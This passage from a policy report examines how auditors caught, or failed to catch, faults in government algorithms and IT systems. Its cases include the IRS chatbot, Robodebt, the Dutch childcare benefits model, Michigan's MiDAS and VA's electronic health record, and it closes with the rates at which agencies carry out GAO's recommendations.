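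| IRS models for selecting tax returns | — | — | May 2025 | IRS agreed; recommendations open in January 2026 | Missing process |
| IRS collection chatbot | December 2021 | August 2024 | Privately in June 2025, publicly in June 2026 | IRS says it has corrected the responses; Spanish search box requested | Measured error and missing process |
| VA chat tools | By October 2025 | October 2025 | Warning in January 2026, full report in June 2026 | First steps in early 2026; guidance due April 2027 | Missing process |

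The delays came at different stages. The tax chatbot ran for 32 months before the audit began, and another seven months passed before the auditors tested it. Once they told the IRS what was wrong, the repair was simple. More auditors might have shortened the wait for testing. With facial recognition, the longest delays came after GAO reported, when agencies were slow to assess risks or were waiting for a department's policy, so hiring more auditors would not have helped much.

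Publication dates can make auditors look slower than they are. The IRS knew about the chatbot's faults a year before the public did. VA OIG took three months to issue its warning, even though a government shutdown stopped its work for more than three weeks. It finished analysing its evidence on 5 February 2026 but did not publish the full report until 11 June. If it had held its findings for that report, VA's leaders might have waited another five months for a formal warning.

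Early warnings therefore make audits more useful with little extra effort. They work best when the agency can fix the problem quickly, as with a broken link. But VA's clinicians could keep using the chat tools while the department worked out its guidance, and the inspectors did not recommend suspending clinical use in the meantime.

### Why auditors rarely measure errors

Only one of the seven audits in the table measured errors in a system's answers, and none documented harm to a particular person. Other audits show the same pattern. The Agriculture Department's inspection began in July 2025, and its May 2026 report found missing approvals and reviews. GAO found that the IRS had not finished documenting AI models used to select returns for a research programme, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. GAO (2024) found gaps in Homeland Security's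 privacy policies for surveillance technology, and noted that the department planned to check its AI tools for bias but did not require such checks for all its other tools.

Auditors have documented harm that was already visible. In September 2020, the Homeland Security inspector general reported on a data breach at Customs and Border Protection the year before. According to Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020), a subcontractor's employee had used an unencrypted USB drive to copy travellers' face images from a pilot at the Texas border. The breach exposed 184,000 images, and at least 19 ended up on the dark web. The harm came from careless handling of the data rather than a wrong face match.

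Audits have measured few errors, partly because missing processes are easier to prove. If an auditor asks for a test report and the agency has none, that is a finding. To measure errors, she needs cases for which she knows the right answer. The tax auditors could judge the chatbot's replies by reading them, but to check a face match, an auditor has to know who is in the photo. To check a clinical note, she needs a recording of the visit and a clinician to compare the two. At VA, she could not have found out which notes a chat tool had written.

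Agencies are usually better placed to do this work. On 17 January 2025, Homeland Security published detailed performance tests of selected uses of facial recognition. According to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS's Use of Facial Recognition*, the department had tested the most significant uses at its own facility in Maryland. An auditor can examine how the department ran such tests and whether it reported them honestly, and this is much cheaper than building another laboratory.

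If agencies stopped testing their systems because auditors would look at them later, the auditors would have to take the measurements themselves. They have seldom done this so far, and the only clear example here involves a chatbot with preprogrammed answers. An audit that finds only that a process is missing can still lead to better measurements later, as happened at CISA. GAO's first audit of CISA's personal-data detector could report only that the agency had not checked the reliability of its data, but a second audit could start from the tool's monthly rate of false detections.

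## Who discovered the best-known failures of government algorithms, and how late?

Auditors of US federal AI have measured few errors and documented little harm, so we can't tell from their record how soon an audit would catch a serious failure. Better evidence comes from Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, where benefit agencies used automated systems, much like the fraud model in the earlier examples, to decide whom to suspect of fraud or overpayment. All three agencies wrongly pursued thousands of people, and it is now public when each system started and stopped.

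### Robodebt

Centrelink, which pays Australian benefits, compares claimants' reported income with tax records. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, reports that this comparison used to turn up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest and could demand pay records from employers. In 2015 the department that ran Centrelink decided to automate the work so it could pursue every discrepancy since 2010. It began a pilot in April 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and launched the fully automated system in September 2016.

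The error came from averaging income. A claimant's benefit depends on her income in each fortnight, but the tax record shows only a total for a longer period. If she did not enter her fortnightly earnings, the system divided the total evenly. Suppose a casual worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income while she does. If her employer's record covers the whole year, the system spreads her $13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $500 in every fortnight she was on benefits.

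She could correct this only with old payslips, sometimes from six or seven years earlier, although the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for two years. The department no longer asked employers for payslips. In 2016, the department sent debt notices under the automated system to 126,571 people. The Federal Court later said the government had unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people.

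Claimants publicly warned about Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, received 331 complaints about the system between November 2016 and March 2017. Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, published his review on 10 April 2017, seven months after the full launch. That is as fast as almost any of the US audits described earlier, so delay by the official reviewer does not explain why Robodebt continued.

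The review found many problems with how the department treated people. The department's letters left out the helpline number and did not explain averaging, and the system automatically added a 10 percent fee to some debts. The review also describes five people whose debts fell from a total of $16,211 to $1,210 after staff reassessed them. People with grievances are not a typical sample, but these cases show how large the errors could be.

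Yet Glenn was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to" the department. He had compared them with the system's own business rules, which included averaging. The review expressly did not comment on the policy behind the scheme, and it did not address whether social security law allowed the government to claim a debt based on an average.

About a fifth of the people contacted turned out to owe nothing, and critics called this a 20 percent error rate. Glenn disagreed, because the department was entitled to ask about discrepancies and the old manual process had produced a similar share. But the figure could not have revealed the averaging problem. It left out people who owed something but less than the system claimed, and people whose income the system averaged because they never replied. The department told Glenn that it had not modelled how many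 debts would be too high. He suggested testing a sizeable sample, which was probably the most useful idea in the review.

The Royal Commission later found that the Ombudsman's review's silence on legality "gave the scheme a veneer of legitimacy", as reported in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The Ombudsman's office had not obtained outside legal advice or recommended that the department do so.

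The department accepted all eight of the review's recommendations, and in April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" in carrying them out. The department had improved the scheme's letters and website, but the scheme was unlawful, and the department kept raising debts from averages alone until that November. Tribunal members had also ruled against averaging in many individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* credits the eventual remedy to activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid.

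An upfront requirement already covered Robodebt's central fault, because a government needs legal authority before it claims money from people. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that a second department, responsible for social security policy, warned in January and February 2015 that averaging might need new legislation. The minister signed a document that mentioned this, but the Royal Commission found that the proposal later put to Cabinet was misleading. Robodebt is therefore evidence against relying on an upfront rule when the people who want the system also control what decision-makers are told.

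The department had also run a pilot, so a rule that merely required "testing" might have changed nothing. A useful test would have been to take old cases in which staff had obtained real payslips, recalculate each debt from average income, and compare the result with the original debt. The department had been investigating about 20,000 cases a year, so it probably had the data.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

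The Dutch tax administration's benefits office began using a risk model in April 2013, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022). The model scored benefit applications, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand.

One input to the risk score was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International found that applicants without it received higher scores (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Officials demanded tens of thousands of euros from parents who had done nothing wrong. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* describes thousands of families in debt and parents who lost their homes.

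The model selected which applications to check, but officials decided what repayments to demand. Consultants at PwC also found messages in which tax officials had judged the risk of fraud by people's nationality and appearance. A bias test before launch would have exposed the model's use of citizenship, but it would not have made the repayment demands less harsh.

Parents and their lawyers fought individual cases for years. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, more than four years after the model's launch, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then pursued the story. In 2020 the data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The benefits office stopped using the model that July. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's equivalent of GAO, published its first audit of algorithms,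 *Understanding algorithms*, in January 2021, the same month the government resigned over the scandal.

Binding law eventually helped stop the Dutch model. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance. The model was five years old by then, and without enforcement it ran for two more years. Officials cited the GDPR when they stopped it, because their written assessment had not adequately described the privacy risks or what they were doing about them. If such a requirement had been enforced in 2013, somebody would probably have had to justify the citizenship variable.

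### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 for $47 million, according to a Guardian article reposted by Boing Boing (2016). MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and issued findings of fraud, which staff did not at first have to check. The agency then imposed the highest fraud penalties of any US state and took money from people's wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology. Officials would neither confirm nor deny that transferring data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe to MiDAS had introduced errors.

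Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) covers October 2013 to August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020) puts the number of people falsely accused at up to 40,000.

The state auditor reported in February 2016 that only 8 percent of appealed MiDAS fraud findings had been upheld. Innocent people have more reason to appeal, so this figure does not establish the 92 percent error rate that Open Minds reports. A review of fraud cases, made public in December 2016, provides better evidence. It found that 93 percent of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017).

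Claimants and their lawyers noticed MiDAS's failures long before the auditor reported them. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a graph in the audit cited by FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). FOX 17 had been reporting on MiDAS for a year when a second audit came out in April 2016. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the second audit found the agency had not properly told people why it was accusing them.

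The auditor may still deserve some credit for the repair. In autumn 2015, during the first audit, the agency said staff would double-check fraud findings. The prospect of a bad audit could have prompted this, but so could the appeals and the television coverage.

In a 2011 audit, the same office had criticised the agency for the opposite problem, missing overpayments and fraud, and estimated that these and other mistakes had cost the state $260 million (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011). There is no evidence that this criticism led to the faults in MiDAS. But auditors who count only the money an agency fails to recover give it a reason to accuse more people.

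MiDAS is the clearest case for a pre-launch test. Because 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, a reviewer who checked ten at random would have found about nine errors on average. The agency now requires a person to verify fraud findings. If that rule had applied from the start and staff had actually examined the evidence, they would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

### Who noticed, and which errors stay hidden

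| System | Launch | First public alarm | First official review | Faulty practice ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Pilot in April 2015, full automation in September 2016 | Claimants, late 2016 | Ombudsman, April 2017 | November 2019 |
| Dutch benefits risk model | April 2013 | Parents and lawyers, by 2017 | Ombudsman, August 2017 | July 2020 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Claimants and lawyers, by April 2015 | State auditor, February 2016 | Autumn 2015 |

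In all three cases, people who had lost money, or their lawyers, found the failure before the official reviewers did. This is fire-alarm oversight, and it exposed the failures because a demand for repayment is hard to overlook. Even so, it took years to stop two of the three systems.

An error can last longer when nobody notices its effects. The Dutch probation service uses an algorithmic system in about 44,000 cases a year to help estimate whether someone will reoffend, and judges use the resulting reports in sentencing. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that inspectors found the system was wrong 20 percent of the time. Since 2018, the service had mixed up the formulas for convicted people and suspects in one of its algorithms, OxRec. It had also left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners.

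In most cases these faults made the risk look too low. A defendant whose score is too low has no reason to complain, and his victims never see the formula. Official inspectors found this failure, which is a success for after-the-fact review, but it took them about eight years. Calculating a few scores by hand before launch and comparing them with the software's would probably have revealed the swapped formulas in an afternoon.

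### Nine Dutch algorithms on the auditors' bench

The Netherlands Court of Audit has gone further than most auditors in examining individual algorithms, but it first had to write its own test. Its report *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) says the government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms when the auditors began this work in 2021. The auditors assembled one from existing law and standards, including the GDPR, the constitutional ban on discrimination and an international information security standard. The resulting test covers governance, data and models, privacy, and IT management, with ethical principles included in all four.

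For the 2022 audit, the auditors chose nine algorithms that were in use, had a large impact on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then judged the remaining risk, taking into account anything else that reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on one or more of the main points.

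| Result | Algorithms | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (3) | Medical fitness to drive; addresses for traffic fines; checks on welfare payments | Safeguards in place for the main risks |
| Failed (3) | Business support during the pandemic; housing benefit; state pensions | Weak control over who could see or change the algorithm and its data |
| Failed (3) | Police crime forecasts; identity checks on migrants; passport photo quality | Several faults, such as no bias checks or poor oversight of suppliers |

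The audit of the passport photo check found a risk of discrimination but did not establish whether there was any, because the auditors worked from documents and interviews and did not run photos through the system. The identity data agency had outsourced the algorithm without a clear agreement on how it should work. The agency did not know which variables the software used, so it could not tell whether the software rejected some groups' photos more often.

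Of the nine algorithms, only the passport and police systems lacked a data protection impact assessment. When some of the organisations disputed the results, the auditors replied that they had based their requirements on existing laws, guidelines and standards. Without that basis, the dispute would have been about the auditors' opinions.

None of the six algorithms stopped running because of the audit. The responsible minister asked each organisation's own technology and privacy officers whether it was safe to continue while they fixed the faults, and concluded from their answers that it was. The auditors called the responses of the police and the migration department worrying.

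The auditors originally listed the childcare scandal's risk model but dropped it because the benefits office had already switched it off. They noted that without the model, the office needed more staff to check applications. They also dropped a 2019 pilot algorithm that looked for misuse of personal care budgets and had given promising results. The health minister halted the pilot because a national launch needed a change in the law, and by early 2022 the government had still not decided whether to seek one. An upfront requirement therefore stopped what was perhaps a good system before launch.

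### Later audits in the Netherlands and Britain

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 organisations reported using at the time or in the past. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5 percent appeared in the public algorithm register. The organisations did not know whether 35 percent of the systems in use were performing as expected. The auditors also saw an incentive for organisations to classify systems as low-risk, because the EU's AI Act places strict conditions on high-risk ones. US agencies have the same incentive to keep a system out of the high-impact category.

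In 2026 the Dutch auditors examined iTrechter, which the police use to apply profiles to data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. The auditors' answers to parliament appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The police had justified the characteristics in each profile, and a prosecutor reviewed the justifications. But the police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment or taken any measures against indirect discrimination. Auditors had already criticised the force four years earlier for having no such assessment of its crime forecasts.

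Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) and found that 37 percent had deployed AI. A year earlier, in its audit of the Department for Work and Pensions' accounts, the office had warned that the department had only a limited ability to test whether one of its machine-learning models treated some groups unfairly. The department was using the model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. Like the Dutch audit of nine algorithms, this audit identified a missing check but did not determine whether the model was biased.

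### The failures nobody hears about

Famous cases make auditors look worse than they are. Suppose 100 government algorithms have serious faults. Auditors catch 70 early, and the agencies fix them with little press coverage. Of the other 30, three become national scandals. Anyone who studied only those three would conclude that auditors never catch faults in time.

Rotterdam's audit office may have caught one of the 70. In 2021 it warned that a model for predicting welfare fraud might be using people's gender and neighbourhood, according to Compact. An opposition politician asked questions in parliament, and the minister declined to order a national investigation. The case is less well known outside the Netherlands than the childcare scandal.

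Robodebt, the Dutch model and MiDAS therefore show how audits fail, but not how often they succeed. Robodebt is the most instructive of the three because an official reviewer examined the system early, with access to its documents and staff, and still published a report that did not address whether the system was legal.

The same bias hides the successes of upfront requirements, since a model that fails its test before launch never harms anyone and seldom makes the news. A fair comparison would need the histories of ordinary systems, including those that agencies quietly abandoned. The Dutch survey provides some of this information. The organisations had shut down 141 of their 433 AI systems, and they said 82 of these had worked as well as expected or better. The other 59 had either fallen short of expectations or never been properly evaluated.

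## What does the audit record on federal IT projects show?

Federal IT has a fuller audit record than the famous scandals because GAO has reviewed IT projects for decades and agencies have had many chances to act on its findings. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 percent of it to run and maintain existing systems.

### A decade on the High-Risk List

GAO keeps a High-Risk List of federal activities that it considers especially vulnerable to waste and mismanagement or in need of major reform, and updates it every two years. It added IT acquisitions and operations in 2015, after decades in which too many projects had failed outright, or had run late and over budget while contributing little to agencies' work. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (January 2025) describes the same failures. GAO blames poor planning, badly defined requirements and weak oversight by senior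 officials, especially agencies' chief information officers (CIOs).

To leave the list, an area must meet five criteria: committed leaders, enough people and resources, a plan that deals with root causes, monitoring of whether the fixes work, and demonstrated progress. In April 2023, IT management fully met only the first. By January 2025, GAO thought OMB had become less committed.

GAO has had good access to records and has given agencies much the same advice for years. If repeated audits were enough to fix technology management, IT should have left the list by now. The audits may still have helped, since nobody knows how many more projects would have failed without them.

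### The veterans' health record

The Department of Veterans Affairs has spent more than two decades trying to replace VistA, its patient health record system. Harris (2026) told Congress in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* that VA abandoned three attempts over poor planning, high costs and missing capabilities. In 2018 VA contracted with Cerner, which Oracle later bought, for a commercial system that the Defense Department was also installing. The first site was the VA medical centre in Spokane, Washington.

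Auditors warned VA about Spokane before the launch. In April 2020, the inspector general estimated that the hospital would need as many as 84 workarounds for 62 functions missing on the first day. One missing function was online prescription refills, and VA OIG (2022) told Congress that the workaround could have left patients without critical medicines. VA OIG also reported that hospital leaders were planning for a 30 percent drop in productivity.

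GAO then examined the test results. Its *Electronic Health Records* (2021) reports that in late September 2020, VA still had 17 critical faults open, any of which could make the system fail, and 361 high-severity faults, which could also cause failure but had acceptable workarounds. VA's testing plan required it to resolve both kinds before launch. GAO recommended a delay until VA had done so, and briefed congressional staff on 22 October. VA launched two days later with no critical faults open and 306 of the 361 high-severity faults closed. Users had accepted workarounds for 47 of the remaining 55.

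GAO counted this as following its advice. VA is unlikely to have repaired 17 critical faults in two days, so it had probably heard GAO's concerns earlier or was already following its plan. Either way, the audit came while VA could still postpone the launch, and an upfront requirement gave GAO a clear standard to apply.

The new system harmed patients anyway. If a clinician's order for a scan or an appointment had incomplete routing information, the software sent it to an "unknown queue" without alerting the clinician. Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* (2022) reports that about 11,000 orders went there between October 2020 and June 2021, including 8,500 for radiology. VA staff later linked the queue to 149 cases of harm, which VA OIG lists as 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor.

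Oracle Cerner had not told users that the queue existed, according to VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022). The pre-launch tests either missed it or did not lead anyone to treat it as critical. A tester who sent an incomplete order and checked where it arrived would probably have found the problem, but someone had to think of that test. Upfront testing can fail too, and an auditor who checks only whether the agency has fixed the faults it knows about will miss the same problem.

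VA's patient safety staff investigated the queue long before the inspector general reported on it. They sent a team to Spokane in May 2021, and in December they rated the risk as major, frequent and very difficult to detect. VA's deputy secretary had been told of the harm by late 2021. Yet VA launched the system at four more sites between March and June 2022. The inspector general published his report that July, 21 months after the first launch. An earlier report might have put more pressure on VA's leaders, but they would have learned little from it.

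The VA inspector general made two recommendations. VA followed one by evaluating the queue and the measures to control it. The other was to review how Oracle Cerner had failed to disclose the queue, and the inspector general closed it as not implemented.

GAO had also advised VA in February 2021 to postpone deployment at further sites until it had dealt with all serious test findings. VA formally agreed, but Army Times' *Watchdog suggests VA halt medical records overhaul until lingering issues are resolved* (2021) quotes a spokeswoman saying VA could keep deploying the system while it fixed the problems. VA paused deployment that year after its own strategic review. According to GAO, the next four sites opened with no unresolved critical or high-severity faults.

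Those launches also went badly. In April 2023, VA stopped nearly all further deployments because veterans and clinicians at the five sites said the system was not meeting expectations. The inspector general's reports, including three in March 2022 on problems such as medication management, may have helped VA's leaders take those complaints seriously. But VA had met GAO's condition about test findings and still had a system that many of its users disliked.

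VA has been slower to act on advice about cost and schedule. The original contract had a maximum of $10 billion over ten years. In 2022, an independent estimate put the cost of the whole programme at $49.8 billion, including infrastructure and many years of maintenance. GAO asked for an updated estimate and schedule in March 2025, and congressional committees demanded them by the end of September 2025. In September 2026, Harris testified that VA had provided only a notional schedule and no cost estimate.

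VA went ahead with the rollout anyway. It installed the system at 13 sites in six months of 2026 and plans 26 more in 2027, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. Oliverio reported in November 2026 that auditors were still waiting for the records behind VA's new estimate of $56.5 billion (*VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*).

The 2026 launches may have gone better. VA officials say the first four hospitals, all in Michigan, are generally meeting their performance targets, though a survey of users is unfinished. VA has also carried out more of GAO's 18 recommendations, with 11 left to complete in November 2026, down from 16 in December 2025. But GAO made most of these recommendations to prepare VA for wider deployment, and VA expanded to 13 more sites before completing them.

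### Agencies that rate their own projects

In 2009, OMB launched the IT Dashboard, a public website where each agency's CIO rates the risk of its major IT investments. Under a 2014 law, an investment that stays high-risk for four consecutive quarters must undergo a special review. If it is still high-risk a year after the review, OMB must deny it new development money until the CIO finds that the agency has dealt with the causes of the risk, though this funding rule does not apply to the Defense Department. A CIO who gives a project a bad rating may therefore endanger its budget.

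GAO has tested the ratings by assessing projects from their own risk documents and comparing the results. The table combines GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) with GAO's *IT Dashboard*, which came out in October 2026:

| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings compared | 95 | 53 |
| GAO agreed with the CIO | 22 (23%) | 27 (51%) |
| GAO saw more risk | 60 (63%) | 24 (45%) |
| GAO saw less risk | 13 (14%) | 2 (4%) |
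| CIO had not updated the rating on time | 40 (42%) | 21 (40%) |

Agreement more than doubled, which may be partly because of the first audit. But the 2016 sample contained only projects spending at least 80 percent of their budget on development, which are probably harder to rate than established systems.

The share of late ratings hardly changed, even though the standard became easier. OMB required monthly updates in 2016 but later dropped that rule. GAO marked its recommendations for more frequent updates as implemented, even at the Defense Department, where three of 26 investments had gone a full year without an update.

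In 2026, when GAO and a CIO disagreed, the CIO had almost always given the more optimistic rating. This can happen without dishonesty. If a project rated low-risk falls behind and nobody updates its rating, the Dashboard still shows it as low-risk.

Homeland Security's ratings of its IT investments show that an audit recommendation can be recorded as implemented without solving the problem. In 2016, GAO told the department to make sure its ratings reflected each investment's ability to achieve its goals. The department agreed and issued new scoring guidelines in April 2017, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. In 2026, GAO made almost the same recommendation. This time the department disagreed (Bracken, 2026, *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says*). The departments of Commerce and Defense also rejected GAO's recommendations, while five agencies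 accepted all of theirs.

OMB announced in April 2026 that it would retire the Dashboard, which the federal CIO at the time called costly and inefficient. OMB promised a replacement but gave no date.

Agencies also decide which of their AI uses are high-impact. If these labels follow the pattern of IT ratings, many will be too low, and some will go out of date as staff rely on a tool more heavily. AI labels may also be harder to check. GAO could compare CIOs' ratings with IT projects' risk documents, but an agency that decides early that an AI use is not high-impact may never write an assessment for an auditor to examine.

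An accurate rating also does little good if nobody acts on it. GAO's *IT Portfolio Management* (2024) found eight agencies with investments that had been high-risk for four consecutive quarters. Five did not hold the required reviews, and the other three held reviews that did not meet the law's requirements. OMB had not followed the funding rule either, arguing that no investment met the legal conditions for losing funding, although GAO had identified the high-risk investments using OMB's own guidance.

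### Purchases without recorded lessons

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at four agencies, including VA, and found that none was systematically collecting lessons from buying AI. All four told GAO they were not prepared to share lessons, which could help agencies learn from one another's mistakes. GAO recommended that each agency require its officials to systematically collect lessons, and all four agreed.

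Buyers of AI could use lessons like the one from the unknown queue. An agency buying a model to sort benefit claims could require the vendor by contract to disclose what happens to claims the model can't process. If VA officials never record such a lesson, officials at other agencies will have to learn it from their own claimants.

GAO's review also shows how audits can help with a new technology. No single agency would have noticed that all four had the same gap. But the review took 18 months, and it recommended that agencies start collecting lessons from purchases made as far back as 2018.

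### What the FITARA scorecards added

Audits of IT have worked better when Congress graded agencies on the results. The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), the 2014 law behind the Dashboard's funding rule, gave CIOs at the major civilian agencies more power over IT budgets and required annual reviews of what agencies own. Since 2015, a House committee has published scorecards that give each major agency letter grades and has questioned officials about them at hearings. GAO testified that the scorecards have "served as effective oversight tools", according to FORUM's *Information Technology and Cybersecurity*.

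One improvement was in how agencies managed software licences. In May 2014, GAO found that only two of 24 agencies had comprehensive policies for managing them, so agencies could easily pay for software that nobody used. The committee later added licences to its scorecard. By January 2024, agencies had reported saving about $2.1 billion, and by the end of that year they and OMB had carried out all but two of the audit's 136 recommendations.

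Agencies also got better at tracking what software they had. In 2016, only four of 24 fully met GAO's standards for a list of their applications, but by December 2024 agencies had carried out all of GAO's recommendations on the subject. They were slower to strengthen the position of their CIOs. Congress created the job in 1996, but in 2018 none of the 24 agencies had policies that fully covered the job's legal duties. Fourteen had fixed this by December 2024.

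GAO's audits contributed to these gains, but so did FITARA and the scorecards, and we can't separate their effects with the available evidence. The law set duties that agencies could not dismiss as an auditor's opinion. The grades made it easy to compare agencies, and the hearings made officials answer to members of Congress. In terms of the earlier worked example, the scorecards raised the chance of detection and made the consequences of being caught worse.

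The improvements were mostly in things that are easy to count. In January 2024, GAO found that none of the nine agencies it reviewed could fully tell whether it had bought too many or too few licences for its five most widely used products. Federal IT stayed on the High-Risk List throughout, because a department can earn a better grade for managing licences while its largest project runs years late.

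Congress could publish a similar scorecard for AI, perhaps grading agencies on how many of their high-impact systems passed a test before launch. The scorecard would need an upfront requirement to grade against. Congress would also have to check that agencies were not improving their grades by classifying fewer systems as high-impact.

### How far IT projects resemble AI systems

Much of what the IT record shows should also apply to AI. Agencies buy both from vendors who know the product better than they do, and the officials who assess the risks often want the project to go ahead. Agencies also rely on chief AI officers, whose role is similar to that of CIOs. GAO said in January 2025 that it was unclear how effective these new officers would be, and the slow progress of CIOs is a reason for doubt.

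In some ways, AI may be easier to correct. A benefits agency could often suspend a fraud model and go back to manual checks, whereas a hospital can't switch off health records that doctors need every day. AI tools can also be much smaller than VA's records system, so a single audit can examine a tool thoroughly, as GAO did with the personal-data detector at Homeland Security.

AI is harder to audit because an agency can introduce a chat tool in weeks, before auditors have heard of it. VA's programme, by contrast, has lasted nine years, long enough for GAO to publish five reports and follow up on them.

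AI can also get worse after an agency approves it. The unknown queue followed a fixed rule, so once staff understood it, they knew which orders to look for. Ordinary software can change through updates, but a model's accuracy can decline even without one, because the people and circumstances it is used to assess no longer resemble those in its training data. Many agencies also buy AI as a continuing service, and the vendor may replace the model behind it.

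Suppose a fraud model wrongly stops 3 percent of honest claims when the agency tests it, and the rate rises by half a percentage point every three months. If an audit took as long as GAO's 18-month review of AI purchases, the error rate would double to 6 percent by the time it ended. The test before launch would not have revealed this increase. If the agency measured the rate every three months against a limit of 4 percent, it would see the rate reach that limit after six months, a year before the audit ended.

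## How often do agencies act on what auditors recommend?

When an auditor reports that a fraud model is stopping too many legitimate claims, the model keeps stopping them until the agency acts. According to GAO's government-wide figure for fiscal 2025, agencies had carried out 77 percent of its recommendations that were at least five years old. The figure excludes newer recommendations.

### The government-wide rate

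To calculate the rate, GAO takes all the recommendations it made in one fiscal year, waits, and then works out what share agencies have fully carried out. It used to wait four years. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* explains in a footnote that it now waits five:

| Rate published for fiscal | Recommendations made in fiscal | Years allowed | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
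| 2020 | 2016 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 2017 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | 5 | 77% |

The last two rows describe the same recommendations. Agencies had carried out 70 percent of them by September 2024 and 77 percent a year later. Because agencies had an extra year to act, the rise does not mean that they have become more responsive. To find out whether they have, we would need the four-year rate for recommendations made in fiscal 2021, which GAO's table leaves out.

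GAO announced the change in advance, in its *Performance and Accountability Report 2024*, and had a sensible reason for it. Agencies often keep working on recommendations into the fifth year, which adds four percentage points to the rate on average. Adding that to the 2020 to 2023 rates gives rough five-year rates of 79 to 81 percent. By that estimate, agencies did slightly worse on the 2020 recommendations than on earlier ones, even though they gained seven points in the fifth year instead of the usual four.

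GAO missed its target of 80 percent in 2025. It blames the growing complexity of the government's problems, which often involve several agencies. It has kept the target for 2026 and 2027, but agencies now have an extra year to reach it.

Some recommendations take much longer than five years to carry out. In 2016, GAO reported that people with federal student loans, especially on the Pacific coast, had trouble reaching the call centres that handle their loans. It recommended minimum opening hours, and the Education Department set them in October 2024. Other recommendations have saved a lot of money. After GAO criticised the Small Business Administration's fraud controls in 2021, the agency tightened them and saved $16.6 billion by turning down ineligible or fraudulent applications for pandemic loans.

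### Comparing recommendations of the same age

The rates for technology look similar at first. By January 2025, agencies had carried out all but 463 of the 1,881 IT management recommendations GAO had made since 2010, or 75 percent. For IT and cybersecurity together, the rate was about 77 percent of 5,300 recommendations since 2010, according to a GAO count reported by FORUM. The rate for cybersecurity alone was higher, at about 84 percent of more than 4,000 recommendations by August 2025, according to GAO.

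However, these totals mix recommendations from 2010 with others only a few months old. Suppose two agencies both carry out 20 percent of their recommendations within a year and 80 percent within five. One received 150 recommendations five years ago and 50 last year, so it has carried out 130 of 200, or 65 percent. The other received 50 five years ago and 150 last year, so it has carried out 70 of 200, or 35 percent. The two agencies are equally responsive, but the second looks much worse because more of its recommendations are recent.

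AI recommendations are mostly new, so the same problem affects them. Of the 35 recommendations in the December 2023 AI audit, agencies had carried out four by July 2025, according to GAO. That is 11 percent, but after only 19 months. The table sets this result beside others described earlier:

| Recommendations | Age when counted | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-data detector at CISA | 11 months | 8 of 8 |
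| Federal AI requirements | 19 months | 4 of 35 (11%) |
| Outside facial recognition systems | Almost 5 years | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| All GAO recommendations from fiscal 2020 | 4 to 5 years | 70% |
| The same recommendations a year later | 5 to 6 years | 77% |
| IT management since 2010 | Up to 15 years | 1,418 of 1,881 (75%) |

Only the facial recognition audit is old enough to compare with the government-wide rate. Agencies carried out 65 percent of its recommendations, a little below that rate. But GAO closed four of the others because the agencies had stopped using the outside systems, which protects the public at least as well as a risk assessment would. Excluding those four, agencies carried out 17 of 22, or 77 percent. So there is little sign that agencies ignore recommendations about AI more often than other recommendations, though one audit is weak evidence.

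### The 35 AI recommendations

GAO's public list shows four of the 35 recommendations as implemented and 31 as open. The newest progress note on the list is from August 2024, so agencies may have done more since then.

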